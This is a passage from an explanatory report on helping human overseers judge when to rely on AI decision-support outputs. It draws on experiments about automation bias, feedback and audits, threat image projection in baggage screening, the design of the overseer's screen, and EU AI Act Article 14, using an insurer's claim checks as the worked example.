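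A warning didn't help either. Half of the participants had read a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warned participants accepted 44% of wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others, and were slightly worse at using correct advice. An insurer that expects its system's accuracy to vary shouldn't count on examiners to detect a decline, even if it has told them to be sceptical.

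### How far back the figure should go

Software can track changes more reliably by calculating the system's accuracy over a window, such as the last 50 checked claims. The insurer then has to choose the window's length. Suppose a new invoice format cuts the system's accuracy from 90% to 70% overnight. The table gives the accuracy figure that examiners would see, ignoring chance variation.

| Checked claims since the drop | Last 20 claims | Last 50 claims | Last 200 claims |
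|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% (±13) | 90% (±8) | 90% (±4) |
| 20 | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| 50 | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| 200 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The 20-claim window catches up with a change in accuracy ten times as fast as the 200-claim window, but it produces false alarms. Even if the system's accuracy stays at 90%, the figure for the last 20 claims will be 80% or lower about 13% of the time. Examiners who see the figure rise and fall by chance may start to ignore it, or may change how much they rely on the system when they have no reason to.

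If accuracy drifts steadily instead of dropping suddenly, there is a best length. Call the change per checked claim δ. A window of w claims is on average w/2 claims out of date, so its figure is wrong by about δ × w/2 because of the drift. Chance adds an error with a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The total squared error is

p(1 − p)/w + δ²w²/4

and it is smallest when

w = [2p(1 − p)/δ²]^(1/3)

For a system with accuracy near 90% that loses one percentage point every 100 checked claims, the best window is about 260 claims. If it loses ten points instead, the best window is about 56. The window shrinks by less than a factor of five when accuracy falls ten times as fast, because very short windows give noisy estimates.

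The insurer usually won't know the speed of change in advance. It could calculate the figure over both a short and a long window, show examiners the long-window figure, and have a specialist investigate when the short-window figure falls well below it. The threshold for investigating has to allow for repeated checking, because a difference that would be surprising on one particular day will eventually turn up by chance if someone looks every day.

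Some changes, such as software updates, happen on a known date. The insurer can then restart the count and use the old record only as a starting point in the formula for ideal learning. If the old version was right on 90% of claims, the insurer might give that record the weight of 20 checked claims. If the new version then gets 14 of its first 20 checked claims right, the estimate would be (20 × 0.9 + 14) / 40 = 80%. After 200 checked claims at the same rate, it would be 72%, because the old record would then have little effect.

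All these windows are measured in checked claims. An insurer that checks one claim in ten needs 2,000 claims to fill a 200-claim window. If the supplier updates the system every 1,000 claims, the figure will always mix results from at least two versions.

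## Supplying correct answers when they are late, partial or costly

Checking an insurance claim requires a correct answer, but ordinary oversight work provides few. An insurer that pays a claim may never hear of it again, even if the claim was dishonest. Experiments seldom provide correct answers either. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making, only six of which gave people feedback on outcomes.

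The answers that arrive without effort are often a biased selection. Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the overseer overrides 100 of its outputs, half of them wrongly:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Overridden | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If overseers learn outcomes only for the cases where they accepted the system's answer, the system appears to be right in 850 of 900, or 94%. They never find out that 50 of their overrides were correct and 50 were wrong.

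An overseer who assumes that every override was right will make the opposite mistake, estimating the system's accuracy at 85% (850 out of 1,000) and the accuracy of their own final decisions at 95%. In a yes/no task, both figures are actually 90%. The overseer believes that the review prevented 100 errors, but it prevented 50 and caused 50.

In some jobs, the final decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child-maltreatment hotline that learns the outcome only for reports its staff "screen in" for investigation. The hotline therefore learns the outcome when a worker investigates a report that the algorithm would have dismissed, but not when a worker dismisses a report that the algorithm flagged. It also never learns the outcome of reports that both dismissed.

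### How people fill in missing outcomes

*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested what people learn when they see outcomes only for the options they choose. Sixty-four participants used four cues, such as number of staff, to pick companies that would make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. One group learned the outcome for each of 120 companies. The other group saw 240 companies but learned the outcomes only for those they picked. In a later test without feedback, the first group picked 52% of companies and the second picked 33%.

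The researchers attribute this to people filling in a missing outcome with the one they expect, so they remember a rejected company as unprofitable. However, the researchers found that performance did not suffer, so people can hold false beliefs about the cases they reject and still decide about as well as others.

*Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates how this could happen. The simulated person picks everything above a threshold and adjusts the threshold slightly after each known error. With full feedback, bad picks raise the threshold and missed opportunities lower it. If the person sees outcomes only for picks and assumes that all rejections were right, nothing lowers the threshold. Each rise also leads to fewer picks, and so less feedback. The simulation could reproduce the 33% at many levels of skill, but only when the simulated people overestimated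 how often their rejections were right.

An overseer who learns outcomes only for accepted outputs might drift the same way. They would see the 50 wrong acceptances, each a reason to override more often, but not the 50 wrong overrides, which are reasons to override less. However, the apparent accuracy of 94% would encourage acceptance. These experiments involved no AI, so they can't show which influence would be stronger.

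The drift also depends on how often a positive decision is right. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, gave people feedback only after positive decisions, such as hiring someone. When 50% or 80% of cases deserved a positive decision, these people made fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback. When only 20% did, the difference disappeared. The effect on performance was small after 300 learning trials. Accepting an accurate AI's output is usually right, which resembles the 80% condition, so under-reliance is the likelier danger.

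A wrong belief can also lead people to act in ways that keep them from discovering it is wrong. In two recruitment experiments in *Living and Learning* (2012), people who started with a false belief about which applicants were suitable kept it when their task was to hire well. They hired few applicants, and those few seemed to confirm the belief. When the task was to learn, people hired more applicants and corrected the belief. An examiner who is convinced that the system can't judge injury claims, and overrides it on all of them, will never see evidence to the contrary unless someone looks for it.

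### Auditing a random sample

The insurer can look for it by paying for full investigations of randomly chosen claims from both the accepted and the overridden groups. A simple random sample of 100 of the 1,000 claims would include about 90 accepted claims and 10 overridden ones. Ten are too few to show whether overrides are usually right, so the insurer might investigate 50 from each group instead.

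Suppose the system was right on 47 of the 50 accepted cases and 25 of the 50 overridden ones. Adding these up gives 72%, which is far too low, because overrides make up half of the audit but only a tenth of the work. Each audited case has to count for all the cases it represents:

weight = cases in the group / audited cases in the group

The weight is 900/50 = 18 for accepted cases and 100/50 = 2 for overridden ones, so the estimated accuracy is

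(47 × 18 + 25 × 2) / 1,000 = 90%.

The margin of error on overall accuracy is about 6 points with either sample, but checking extra overrides reduces the margin on the share of overrides that were wrong from about 31 points to 14. The audit is much less informative about over-reliance, because three errors among 50 accepted cases are compatible with anything from about 20 to 150 errors among all 900.

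Investigators should not see the system's mark or the examiner's decision, or automation bias may affect the "correct" answers. The insurer also has to audit randomly chosen claims rather than substitute ones that reach it anyway, such as appeals, because a claimant whom it wrongly paid has no reason to appeal. The audit has to start before the evidence disappears, since nobody can inspect the damage to a car once a garage has repaired it.

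Sometimes the correct answer can be learned only if a particular decision is made. A bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, by Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, proposes deliberately collecting outcomes for groups that a classifier would otherwise ignore. A bank could do the same for its overseers by granting a small random share of the loans they would refuse, though some of those borrowers would default. A hospital couldn't test its doctors' decisions to keep patients by sending some home at random, because those patients could be harmed.

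### Planting cases with known answers

Airports have long supplied correct answers more cheaply by adding fake threats to the X-ray images that baggage screeners search. Real weapons and bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without finding out whether they would notice one, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of between 1% and 4% of real bags.

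A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the item. If it hadn't, colleagues search the bag. A message also appears when a screener misses an item the system added.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck.

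| Reliability | Tests needed per screener, average | Lowest and highest half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (a first indication) | 125 | 93–189 |
| 0.8 (minimum for decisions about individuals) | 214 | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357–728 |

The airport projected items onto about 2.9% of bags, so 125 tests required roughly 4,300 bags. If an insurer planted claims with known answers at the same rate, each examiner would have to review roughly 4,300 claims to complete 125 tests, which could take months.

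The number of tests needed rose as screeners caught a larger share of the items. Once the average passed 90%, no screener could score far above it. Screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the stored images, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average nears 90%.

Screeners' scores on projected items are related to how well they detect real threats. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real threats.

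Some projected items are too easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from one airport. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon seeming to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for items projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose belongings in a tray. The sample included extra images that screeners had missed, and the researchers corrected for this as an auditor who checks extra overrides would. Screeners who learn to spot fakes may search for flaws in the image instead of searching for weapons.

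Testing only for missed threats also rewards people who raise too many alarms. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that some cabin-baggage screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a projected item, while others did so on up to 19% of bags. The system couldn't count these as false alarms, because a bag might contain a real weapon. For checked baggage, the airport could show stored images of whole bags, half of them harmless, which makes it possible to calculate a screener's actual false-alarm rate and therefore d′, a measure of how well the screener distinguishes threats from harmless bags.

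The insurer should likewise plant both old claims that the system got right and old claims that it got wrong. If the system was wrong on every planted claim, an examiner can get a perfect score on them by always reversing it. Software must also withdraw each planted claim before it triggers a payment, just as the airport removes the projected gun.

Even a balanced set of planted claims can mislead examiners about the system's accuracy. If half of the planted marks are wrong, the feedback will make a 90% accurate system look right only half the time, and examiners may start to reject too many of its marks. The insurer can prevent this by telling examiners that it chose the planted claims to test them, and by separately showing them the system's accuracy as measured by a random audit.

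Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may also wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that it projected no threat image. An examiner who learns that a suspicious claim was not planted still has to investigate it.

### Letting people see the AI fail during training

Planted cases can also go into training, before overseers start live work. Even experts can do badly on wrong suggestions after seeing only correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and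 20%. All the readers started with ten correct suggestions, so the study can't show how much that contributed to their over-reliance.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) compared experiencing failures with reading about them. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that triggered no alarm, while others only learned that failures might occur. Those who had experienced these failures later watched the process more carefully and missed fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

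People seem to have learned only about the kind of failure they experienced, although a study of 24 people could have missed a modest wider benefit. Training an examiner with claims the system wrongly paid may therefore not prepare them for claims it wrongly refuses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is even more pessimistic about training against automation bias, but a trainer who wants to try it should include every kind of error that matters.

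He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked people to look for an AI's weaknesses, hoping this would help where no trustworthy accuracy figure is available. Their 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and highlighted words that explained it. The AI was right on eight of the first ten reviews and eight of the last ten.

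In between, 177 participants "debugged" the AI on eight other reviews. They corrected misleading highlights and judged whether the AI's answer was right, then learned whether the answer was right and which highlights they had missed. The other 57 worked through the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
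| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 36% | 39% |

After debugging, people relied on the AI less and were less accurate about when to rely on it. The drop in correct switches was largest, from 43% to 29%, among those who debugged the AI's wrong answers first. He et al. suggest that a bad first impression causes under-reliance, but their evidence is weak because they detected no effect of debugging, or of the order of the debugging tasks, when they compared the groups.

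The choice of reviews could more simply explain any loss of reliance. The AI was right on only four of the eight debugging reviews. Participants already thought it had been right on about six of the first ten, when it had been right on eight, so the feedback gave them a reason to keep underrating it. The table also suggests that they could hardly tell right advice from wrong to begin with, although each person saw only two wrong answers in each set of ten. Debugging could have made up for this only by teaching them to read the reviews better.

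Trainers who show failures at their true rate need 80 practice cases to include eight errors by a 90% accurate system. Showing failures more often takes fewer cases but makes the system look less accurate than it is. A reasonable compromise is to show many failures, tell overseers that they are over-represented, and give the system's real accuracy before live work begins.

### Answers that arrive late

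An injury claim may take two years to settle. *Why don't they learn*, which discusses why managers keep trusting their intuition in hiring, describes a similar delay. It can take a year or more to find out how well a new employee performs, and the managers who chose that person aren't always told.

Delayed feedback does the most harm to learning that is hard to put into words. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learned to sort items into categories with either immediate or deferred feedback. When the categories followed a rule that people could state, deferring feedback lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. When people had to combine features in a way that is hard to describe, accuracy fell from 82% to 70%. Late feedback may therefore still teach an examiner to compare the invoice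 date with the accident date, but it is less likely to improve their intuition for which files are suspicious.

Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, tried feedback after a shorter delay. Fifty-three people looked for soldiers in images with an AI's help, in five sessions over more than a week. The day after each session, one group received their own score and the AI's, another saw six explained cases with the correct answers, and a third saw only how they ranked. The researchers then built a model to predict each person's reported trust in the AI. The model explained 70% of the variation in trust, which fell to 52% without initial trust but by only two points without the type of feedback. Because the study modeled trust ratings, it doesn't show whether next-day feedback improved reliance.

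Late answers can also bias the accuracy figure, because easy cases close first. If windscreens make up half of all claims but 90% of those closed after a month, the system from the earlier examples will appear to be right on 91.5% of claims when it is actually right on 77.5%. The insurer can avoid this by grouping claims by the month of the decision and waiting until nearly all of a month's claims have closed. Meanwhile, it can show separate figures for windscreens and injuries. When a result arrives, the examiner should see it with the original file and a note of their reasons for the decision, since few people remember a claim from two years ago.

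### When experts have to supply the answer

For some decisions, no outcome will ever settle the matter, and the best available answer is an expert's opinion. Experts make mistakes too, and these count against the AI. In a yes/no task, the AI's measured accuracy is really the rate at which it agrees with the expert, so the earlier formula for agreement applies if their errors are unrelated. An AI that is right on 90% of cases will appear to be right on 82% if the expert is also right on 90%. If the insurer knows the expert's accuracy, q, it can reverse the calculation to find the AI's, p:

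p = (measured accuracy − 1 + q) / (2q − 1)

With a measured accuracy of 82%, this gives a corrected accuracy of 0.72 / 0.8 = 90%. Imperfect answers can therefore still be used to estimate the AI's overall accuracy, but they are much less reliable as feedback on individual cases. Out of 100 cases, the expert will correctly reject nine of the AI's ten errors and wrongly reject nine of its 90 right outputs, so half of the 18 "AI errors" that the overseer sees will be the expert's mistakes.

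Taking the majority verdict of three such experts would triple the cost. If their errors were unrelated, the answers would be 97% accurate and nearly 80% of the apparent AI errors would be real. The actual gain will be smaller because experts tend to get the same ambiguous cases wrong. The insurer could mark cases on which the experts split as "disputed" and leave them out of case-level feedback, but still count them when estimating how much the experts disagree.

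Past expert decisions can sometimes replace a new panel. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* combines known outcomes with information from cases that experts decide consistently. In simulations where only screened-in cases had outcomes, this method performed best in every scenario except its known failure mode. Experts who share a bias can be consistently wrong, and the simulations also varied these shared biases.

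### Text and code that nobody can fully check

When a language model summarises a 60-page claim file or writes a thousand lines of software, the reviewer may not have time to check all of it, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" wouldn't fit an answer that is mostly right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely, but finds no direct test of this in the studies it reviewed. The students gave way more often to a language model's conversation than to its one-line hints, which fits that concern, although the researchers had told that model to be persuasive.

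Feedback becomes possible when someone breaks the output into parts that have correct answers. For a summary, an auditor could draw 20 statements at random and look each one up in the file. The reviewer might learn that 18 had support and see the two that didn't. This check can't reveal omissions, which may be worse than unsupported statements. Finding omissions requires a second person to read the file without seeing the summary, list the facts that matter, such as the date on the repair invoice, and count how many the summary left out. That takes as much work as doing the job by hand, so it is practical only for a small random sample.

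In software, some answers come from automated tests, bug reports and changes that programmers later have to undo. Like the insurer's outcomes, these are selective, because users report bugs only in code that the reviewer accepted, and nothing later shows that a rejected change was good. A team could run a sample of rejected changes through the same tests as accepted ones. But a pass shows only that the code did what the tests checked, so reviewers should see it labelled "passed the tests", not "correct".

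Old bugs make good known-answer cases for code review. A team can take a fault that a language model introduced and someone later fixed, and show a reviewer the code from before the fix. Because the model made the error itself, the error won't look artificial the way a gun projected onto a purse does. The team also needs to include old changes that have proved sound, use reviewers who don't remember the fault, and make sure approving the planted code can't release it.

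## Designing and testing the overseer's screen

Once the insurer has correct answers for a sample of its work, it has to decide which results to show examiners and when. Experiments have mostly tested one element of a screen at a time, so anyone designing a complete screen has to infer the rest.

| When | What the examiner sees | What experiments support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The system's record on this kind of document, as a count with a range | Accuracy figures change how readily people accept outputs, and warnings about a weakness can help people catch errors there | A range stops people from reading too much into a small sample |
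| At the decision | The system's mark, either at once or after the examiner's own judgment | The order changes how readily people accept outputs | The best order differs between kinds of document |
| After the decision | Audit results as they arrive, next to running totals | Case-level feedback can increase the use of a good system | Totals keep one error from outweighing a good record |
| Every few weeks | Who was right when examiners and the system disagreed | People seem to compare their own score with the AI's | Disputes are more useful to examiners than overall scores |

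### Counts instead of percentages

Before judging a handwritten statement, an examiner might read: "The system was right on 70 of the last 100 handwritten statements we checked. Its true accuracy is probably between 60% and 78%." If the screen showed only "70%", the examiner couldn't tell whether the figure came from ten checks or a thousand.

The best evidence for counts comes from a slightly different use. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked lay people to screen 15 photographs of skin for cancer. Participants answered, saw the answer of an AI that was right on 12 of the 15, and could then change their own. Some saw no confidence score, some saw the AI's raw score as a percentage, and some saw a percentage the researchers had corrected to match the AI's real accuracy more closely. The rest saw the corrected score as a count of similar cases.

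Correcting the percentage brought no significant benefit. People who saw counts adjusted their reliance better and were less inclined to stick with their first answer. Cao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which counts improved people's trust in the AI but not their decisions. In both studies the counts described the AI's confidence in a single case, so it is an inference that counts also work for a record of past accuracy.

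The line on the screen should also recommend an action, such as "decide for yourself before you look at the mark", because people often fail to work out what to do from the figure.

### Confidence scores and charts of past results

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six aids that a designer might add next to the AI's output. They recruited 108 people online, 18 for each aid. From each of 20 pairs of meals, participants chose the meal that would better keep a diabetic's blood sugar stable. They then saw the AI's choice, followed by the aid, and could change their answer after each.

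Before seeing an aid, participants could not tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 42% of the cases where it was right and 46% of those where it was wrong. One aid showed the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right. It improved accuracy (p = 0.004) and made people more selective about when to follow the AI. A chart comparing the AI's past results with the participant's did not improve reliance, and its effect on accuracy could have been chance (p = 0.092).

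The chart is the aid most like the record proposed here, so the insurer shouldn't expect too much from showing past results. But the chart did not separate results by kind of meal, and it covered at most 20 decisions.

The evidence for the confidence scores is also weaker than it looks. Every participant saw an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think. A language model estimated the participant's chance of being right, and its instructions included the correct answer to the current question, which no live system would have. The results for explanations are unclear, because one passage of the paper reports that visual explanations improved accuracy and another reports that they did not.

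An insurer that wants to show confidence scores should first check them against its audits. If the system is right on only 75% of the documents to which it gives a 90% confidence score, examiners will do better without the score.

### Whether the advice or the judgment comes first

In the soldier-detection studies, students' reliance on the aid seemed to depend heavily on whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own. In the version already described, students recorded their own answers first, and most later refused to let the aid's answers count towards their reward. In another version, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the aid's answer first and told them it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. These students made errors on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, whatever the aid's accuracy. The researchers concluded that people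 over-rely on advice that comes before their own decision and under-rely on advice that comes after it.

They call this indirect evidence, and the two versions differed in more than the order. Students who saw the advice first could use it on every photograph, while the others made a single choice at the end. Some photographs may also have been hard for both the aid and the students, so students would have made more errors where the aid was wrong even if none of them had followed it.

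The rates can also mislead readers about which error is more common. If the averages held for the 90% accurate aid, 100 photographs would produce about 12 errors from rejecting right answers (90 × 0.13) and about 3 from accepting wrong ones (10 × 0.27). Students were more likely to make an error when the aid was wrong, but most of their errors would still be under-reliance.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied the timing within each experiment. Online participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The participants received no feedback and did not know the AI's accuracy.

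In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They pressed the key on only 27% of those pairs. Having to press the key made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right and somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, although the second difference alone could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not detectably change.

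In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 13% of pairs and followed the AI less on those pairs, probably because they asked when they already doubted it.

In the last experiment, with 86 people, participants first judged each pair alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table compares this method with showing the answer immediately, using rates calculated from the published counts.

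| | AI's answer at once | AI's answer only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 6% | 4% |
| Ended with the AI's answer when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Correct final decisions | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. The experiment with advice on request broadly fits that conclusion, but these figures suggest the opposite. The researchers still report less over-reliance here because they count only cases where people saw the wrong advice and followed it. On 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, participants had already made the same mistake alone. They saw no disagreement, so they had no reason to look again, and an organisation would end up with a wrong output just as it would if they had followed wrong advice.

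Each participant saw only three wrong answers under each method, so the rates for wrong answers are rough. The similar d′ values suggest that the timing mainly changed how often people ended up with the AI's answer, rather than how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones.

*First Impressions* (2026) gives more evidence that late advice has less influence. People who read user reviews before an AI summary often did not change their opinion at all after seeing the summary. People agreed with the summary more when it came first.

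The insurer could therefore decide whether examiners see the system's mark before or after recording their own judgment, based on which is more accurate. Examiners should see the mark at once on kinds of document where the system is clearly more accurate. They should record a judgment first where they are at least as accurate as the system, or where a wrong acceptance would do serious harm. The insurer should still show the mark when it matches the examiner's judgment, since examiners would otherwise never get a second look at the errors they share with the system.

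### An example with 2,000 documents a week

Suppose ten examiners review 2,000 documents a week, 500 each of repair invoices, police reports, medical reports and handwritten statements. The system marks each document "genuine" or "suspect". Each week, auditors pick 25 documents of each kind at random and establish the correct answer for all 100. Each audited document also goes to a second examiner, who judges it without seeing the system's mark. This adds 5% to the examiners' work but measures how accurate they are without the system's help.

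With 25 documents and 90% accuracy, the weekly figure for one kind of document has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Pooling four weeks gives 100 documents of each kind and reduces the margin to about 6 points. Because the screen covers four kinds, at least one weekly figure would fall to 80% or lower in about one week in three, even if the system stayed at exactly 90% on all of them. The chance of at least one four-week figure falling that low is below 1%.

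Suppose the first four weeks produce these results:

| Kind of document | System right, out of 100 | Likely range | Examiners right without the mark, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair invoices | 93 | 86–97% | 81 |
| Police reports | 92 | 85–96% | 79 |
| Medical reports | 90 | 83–94% | 80 |
| Handwritten statements | 70 | 60–78% | 84 |

The figures for invoices, police reports and medical reports are too close to tell apart, and they all lead to the same action. The screen should combine them into one line: "right on 275 of 300, probably 88–94%". Handwritten statements need their own line because the examiners do better than the system on them.

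Examiners can get the same advice more directly from the record of disputes. On the 300 invoices and reports, the system and the second examiner might disagree 75 times, with the system right in 55. On the 100 statements, they might disagree 36 times, with the examiner right in 25. An examiner who reads "when examiners and the system disagree about statements, the examiners are usually right" doesn't have to compare two percentages.

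These should be the whole team's results, because one examiner's record would take four months or more to become useful. Each examiner judges only ten audited documents a week without the mark and disagrees with the system on about three of them. Telling a 90% accurate source from an 80% accurate one took about 50 disputes.

When an audit finishes, the examiner who made the decision should see the document again with the correct answer, the system's mark and the four-week totals. The weekly figures should go to a specialist, who can look for a pattern when one of them drops. If five of the week's 25 invoices were wrong and all five came from the same garage, the specialist should tell examiners without waiting for three more weeks of data.

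### Resetting the record after an update

A new version of the system makes the old performance record unreliable, and examiners may not adjust without help. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), updates can leave people with an outdated understanding of a system, and the joint performance of person and system can drop until people learn how the new version behaves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding that notifying people of an update can help restore trust after failures. A notice without new performance figures might therefore raise reliance before anyone knows whether the new version is better.

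The insurer can get those figures before the new version goes live by running that version on the 400 documents just audited. The old version was right on 345 of them. Suppose the new one corrects 27 of the old errors but makes 12 new ones, for a total of 360. Examiners should see the new total, labeled as the result of a test on earlier documents. They should also see the 12 new errors, because they had learned to leave documents like these to the system. The test is invalid if the supplier trained the new version on the same documents.

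After restarting the live count, the insurer could audit 400 documents in the first week instead of 100, to get 100 of each kind that week. If it can't audit that many, it can show the test result until it has four weeks of live results.

*Update Opacity* (2026) lists several changes besides retraining that can undermine earlier experience with a system, including recalibration, updates to the software it depends on, a redesigned interface and new oversight procedures. Which measurements the insurer should restart depends on the change. New software for reading handwriting could change the system's accuracy, so the insurer should restart the accuracy count. A redesigned screen doesn't change the system's accuracy but may change how examiners respond to the system, so the insurer should keep the accuracy count and measure the acceptance rates again.

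### Testing a format before adopting it

The insurer can use the same 400 audited documents to test the screen. It would randomly assign examiners to the current screen or a new one and give each examiner 200 documents they had not reviewed, about 27 of which would have wrong marks. It would then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong marks. Because the documents come from a random audit, examiners would see errors at the normal rate.

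*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why both rates matter and why the insurer should use its own documents. In the study, 80 people answered ten questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were wrong on four. People who saw only the AI's answer chose it on 62.5% of the questions it got right and found the correct answer on 27.5% of those it got wrong. With a language model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The second figure would not have risen if the explanations had only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers.

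In a similar experiment with 100 people and visual puzzles, the group that saw a language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest share of any format. The differences between formats could be due to chance (p = 0.055 for correcting wrong answers), and not all groups received answers from the same AI model. Still, there is no evidence that the format that worked best for legal reasoning also worked best for puzzles.

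Total accuracy would not be enough to choose between formats. Suppose the insurer tests two new screens and gets these results:

| Screen | Accepts right marks | Accepts wrong marks | Correct final decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 92% | 55% | 86% | 1.28 |
| New, with a large green tick for "genuine" | 97% | 72% | 88% | 1.30 |
| New, with the record for each kind of document | 92% | 40% | 88% | 1.66 |

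Both new screens raise accuracy by the same amount. With the green tick, examiners accept more of the system's output, whether right or wrong, and catch only 28% of its errors, compared with 60% when they see the record.

The insurer should also compare each screen with a simple rule. In the example, following the system on invoices and reports and letting examiners judge statements without it would give 359 correct answers out of 400 (90%), more than either new screen. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison with their puzzles. A rule that took the AI's answer when its probabilities clearly favoured one option, and the participant's answer otherwise, scored 69.5%, while the participants themselves, who could see those probabilities, scored 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

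Such a test needs more people than many organisations have. To detect a difference between two rates of over-reliance, p₁ and p₂, four times out of five, the number of wrong outputs that each group has to judge is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of wrong outputs per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% with 27 wrong outputs each, a group would need about 15 people if everyone were equally prone to over-reliance (ρ = 0). With a more realistic ρ of 0.1, it would need about 51. Ten examiners split into two groups could reveal only a difference of about 30 points or more. A small insurer would have to run the test jointly with other customers of the same supplier.

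Having each examiner try both screens would take fewer people, and Kokje and colleagues did this when they compared different timings. It works less well for feedback, because an examiner who learns from one screen that the system is poor at handwritten statements will still know this when using the other.

Several results should count as failures even if examiners like the new screen:

- Acceptance of right and wrong marks rises together and d′ stays the same, as with the green tick.
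- Over-reliance falls only because examiners reject more marks of both kinds.
- Examiners become more confident but decide no better. In another of Cohen's experiments, 27 people grew more confident after reading or seeing an explanation, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.
- Examiners stop opening the documents on which the system has a good record, so they no longer catch even its obvious errors.
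- Acceptance rises and falls with small changes in the displayed figure that are well within its range.

The last two may take weeks to appear, so the insurer should keep measuring both acceptance rates after it adopts a screen. The weekly audit already supplies the correct answers needed to measure them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Organisations in the European Union will also have legal duties if the law classes their system as high-risk. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design such systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware that people may accept the output without thinking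 or depend on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

The article contains no limit on over-reliance, no reference to under-reliance, and no requirement to measure either. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, a warning made almost no difference to over-reliance, though a warning on the screen might seem to satisfy the article's wording about awareness. Showing overseers the system's accuracy on each kind of case would do more than a warning to help them understand its limitations. The supplier can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it. Only that organisation can calculate accuracy on the cases its own overseers see.

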